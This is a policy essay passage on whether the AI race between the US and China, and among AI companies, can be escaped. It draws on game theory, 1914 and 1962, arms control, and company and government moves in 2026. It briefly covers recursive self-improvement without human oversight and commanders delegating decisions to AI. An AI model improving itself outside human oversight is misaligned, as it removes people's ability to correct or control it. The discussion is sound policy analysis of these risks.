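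Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as cases in which rival governments contained the effects of a new technology, at least for a while. They thought such agreements need a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, technical means of monitoring them and a credible way to punish violators. Their argument supports only part of the claim that an AI race is inescapable. One actor may achieve little by holding back alone, but several acting together can change the incentives.

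### Two games

Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and likewise for B, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that the inescapability claim describes.

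Suppose that if anyone races, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each side's payoff is −10. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. The other cells in which someone races change in the same way.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1.2, −1.2 |

Each side now does best by holding back if the other does and by racing if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than about 44 per cent likely to hold back.

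If r is the chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 5 − 15r, which falls below 3 once r exceeds about 13 per cent. In the extreme case, both sides lose if either finishes, which a critic quoted by Mateusz calls a "suicide race". Holding back then leaves a side no worse off even if its rival races, because both lose anyway.

Repetition can also make restraint worthwhile, even without a risk of disaster. Suppose the players of the first game meet again and again, each round counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, and anyone who catches the other cheating races from then on. A player who cheats unnoticed for k rounds gets a weighted average of 5 − 4 × 0.9ᵏ. For six rounds this is 2.87, less than the 3 from honest restraint, and for seven it is 3.09. Verification can therefore deter cheating in this example if it takes no more than six rounds. But if the winner can dominate its rival for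 good, there are no later rounds in which to retaliate, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter cheating.

### Is there a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI is temporary because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. It said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Companies also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has described distillation campaigns by three Chinese firms that involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

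If followers learn from the leader, the third premise is wrong too. A leader that slowed down would also slow the competitors who copy it, so its restraint would change more than who wins.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. A few countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips, because both depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. The main objection to their view is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. They answer that returns usually diminish and that hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck.

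That answer looked safer when they published it in May 2026 than it did by the autumn. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. His colleague Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Both statements make the first premise harder to dismiss, though neither shows that a lead would be permanent.

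### What each explanation would change

The explanations of 1914 and 1962 lead to different advice. Those based on alliances, shifting power and first-move advantages support changing what competitors stand to gain or lose.

The United States might take great risks for Taiwan, as Germany did for Austria-Hungary, if it believes it cannot replace this partner. According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, nearly all of the most advanced chips come from factories on the island, which China claims. More chip factories elsewhere would reduce American dependence on Taiwan, though they might also make an American promise to defend it less credible.

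Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, also sees a commitment problem. In May 2026 Anthropic urged American policymakers to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American promise not to exploit such a lead, and Ferguson thinks this gives it a motive to act early. Khrushchev could reverse a shift in power by shipping his missiles home in view of American aircraft. A company can't prove in the same way that it has given up an AI model, because it could have kept other copies. Large data centres are easier to observe, so an agreement about computing power would probably be easier to verify than one about models.

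AI might increase the advantage of striking first in a nuclear crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fear that better data processing could reveal the location of submarines and mobile missiles, which would make retaliation less certain and pre-emption more tempting. Arbel and Tokson are sceptical, since many nuclear systems are not on networks that an AI system could attack. Protecting nuclear forces would reduce the danger whoever is right. Leaders should also be wary of assuming that speed decides everything, because the generals of 1914 greatly overestimated the attacker's advantage.

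If the organisational explanation is right, leaders should build in slack and choose steps they can reverse. Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is exceptionally good at finding security flaws, to more than 50 large organisations before releasing it more widely. Like Kennedy's blockade, this left the next step open, because the company could extend access or withdraw it, whereas a developer can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

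Military plans could remove this slack. Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence contractor Palantir, wants the American armed forces to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find out how they fail. Arbel and Tokson warn that commanders in a race will hand too many decisions to AI systems because the systems are faster. In 1962 neither leader fully controlled his own forces, and such delegation could weaken leaders' control further.

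Leadership explanations focus on who decides and what they believe about the opponent. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues that Americans have misread China. The country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. The government has not tried to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would probably require. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

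Published plans are imperfect evidence of what a government intends, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Still, a false belief about a race can start a real one. Kennedy expanded the American missile force partly because of a belief in a missile gap that did not exist, and the resulting lead was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba.

### A crisis of days and a race of decades

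The comparison is limited mainly because Kennedy and Khrushchev settled a thirteen-day crisis but left the arms race in place. In 1963 their governments set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, and joined Britain in signing a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both superpowers continued to build missiles and to test weapons underground. As Ferguson notes, they did not agree to limit their arsenals until the 1970s, because the Soviet Union wanted to catch up first, and even those agreements were fragile.

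October 1962 therefore shows at most that competitors can settle a confrontation during a long race, not that they can leave the race. The years after 1962 are better evidence on whether a race is inescapable, but that evidence is mixed. The superpowers competed to have more missiles while holding back in other areas. This contradicts the claim that competitors must race, though it is compatible with the weaker claim that they can limit a race but not stop it.

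The test ban also shows the role of verification. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, partly by collecting air samples. The U-2 that strayed over the Soviet Union was on such a sampling mission. The two governments could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests out of the ban, and testing moved underground.

### Companies, and beliefs about disaster

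The AI race also involves companies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that legislatures, agencies and courts can bind all the companies in a country at once, whereas no comparable authority can bind governments. Waltz made the same distinction when he explained why wars recur. A race between American companies is therefore easier to escape than one between the United States and China. Advocates of racing reply that if American law slowed American companies, China would take the lead. If they are right, the race between companies is only as inescapable as the race between states.

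Another difference is that Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed about how bad the worst outcome would be. People disagree much more about AI. Some think it could cause human extinction, while Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

The disagreement can lead both sides to race even if only one is complacent. Suppose B puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent and A puts it at 5 per cent. For A, racing alone is worth 5 − 15 × 0.05 = 4.25, so A races whatever B does. B would have kept to an agreement if A did too, but it expects A to race, so it races as well. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore encourage restraint as much as better verification would.

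### What companies and governments did in 2026

If an AI race were strictly inescapable, no leading company would hold back to its own disadvantage. Anthropic probably gave up some sales by limiting Mythos to selected organisations, and it offered them $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 may already have matched Mythos, according to Ferguson, but OpenAI offered it first to people who defend critical computer systems. These decisions count against the strict version of the claim, but they are weaker evidence against a moderate one, because a limited release can also serve a company's interests. Ferguson regards the release of Mythos as a threat to Anthropic's rivals because it showed major customers how powerful the model was.

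Companies have since discussed slowing down together. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), although he recognised that they would help competitors.

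On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could loosen as safeguards improve. Faisal (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future.

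Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Perplexity does not cover that stage, so a limit might work like the test ban, moving competition to whatever the agreement leaves out.

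Companies could make these proposals in either game. In the second, a company that wants to hold back has good reason to say so, because its rivals need to know. In the first, a company wants its rivals to hold back whether or not it intends to do so itself. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a leader has an obvious interest in preserving the current ranking. He agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable but does not trust the industry to police itself. The published figures are better evidence than the declarations because they required a small sacrifice from the companies.

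In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) in effect offers a leadership explanation of the danger. He argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. His argument is plausible for safeguards and testing. But a careful executive may still lose customers to a less careful one, which is why he also wants legislation.

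The American government has relied mostly on voluntary measures. In June, President Donald Trump signed an order asking some AI companies to submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before public release. Ferguson quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who argues that effective self-regulation requires independent experts, wide participation, consequences for staying out and an outside authority with real power. The review offers some outside assessment, but because it is voluntary, it does little to meet the other three conditions.

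In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline.

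The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had earlier said that if the United States did not win in AI, it was "game over". In November he told an audience in New York that the United States and China would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two countries planned to exchange methods for testing models. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

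None of this slows the race. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow it. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The two governments have a rough equivalent of the hotline, a way to talk during an emergency, but no equivalent of the test ban.

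### Arms control or a lead over China

Ferguson wants them to go much further. He proposes that the United States and China, which between them control nearly all advanced AI, stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with nuclear weapons from the late 1960s. He also wants a binding agreement among companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The two countries would have to act soon, because Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to eighteen months.

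Critics of the race framing also want cooperation, but they disagree with Ferguson about the problem. He thinks the race is real and dangerous, while Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race helps to create one, because each country takes the other's investment as a sign of hostility. Contributors to an anthology summarised in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) take positions in between. Verity Harding accepts that nations will compete over AI but thinks calling it an arms race makes collaboration harder. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, shows that domestic pressure can lock states into competition as much as real strategic need can. If the critics are right, leaders could do a good deal by describing the situation differently. On Ferguson's view, they also need terms that each side can check, but he says little about how the checking would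 work.

Those who fear that restraint would give China the lead have a reasonable point about unilateral restraint, because in both games a competitor that holds back while its rival races does worse than one that races. Their argument is weaker against an agreement that both sides can monitor, and weaker still against modest delays by a country that is well ahead. With a one-year lead, American companies could spend several months on safety and stay ahead. But that lead also gives China a reason for alarm, just as Russia's railways reassured France and frightened the German general staff.

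Ferguson expects China to want talks now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1962, and Khrushchev responded by secretly sending missiles to Cuba. A year later, with the Soviet Union still behind, he agreed to the test ban. Weakness can evidently lead a government either to gamble or to negotiate.
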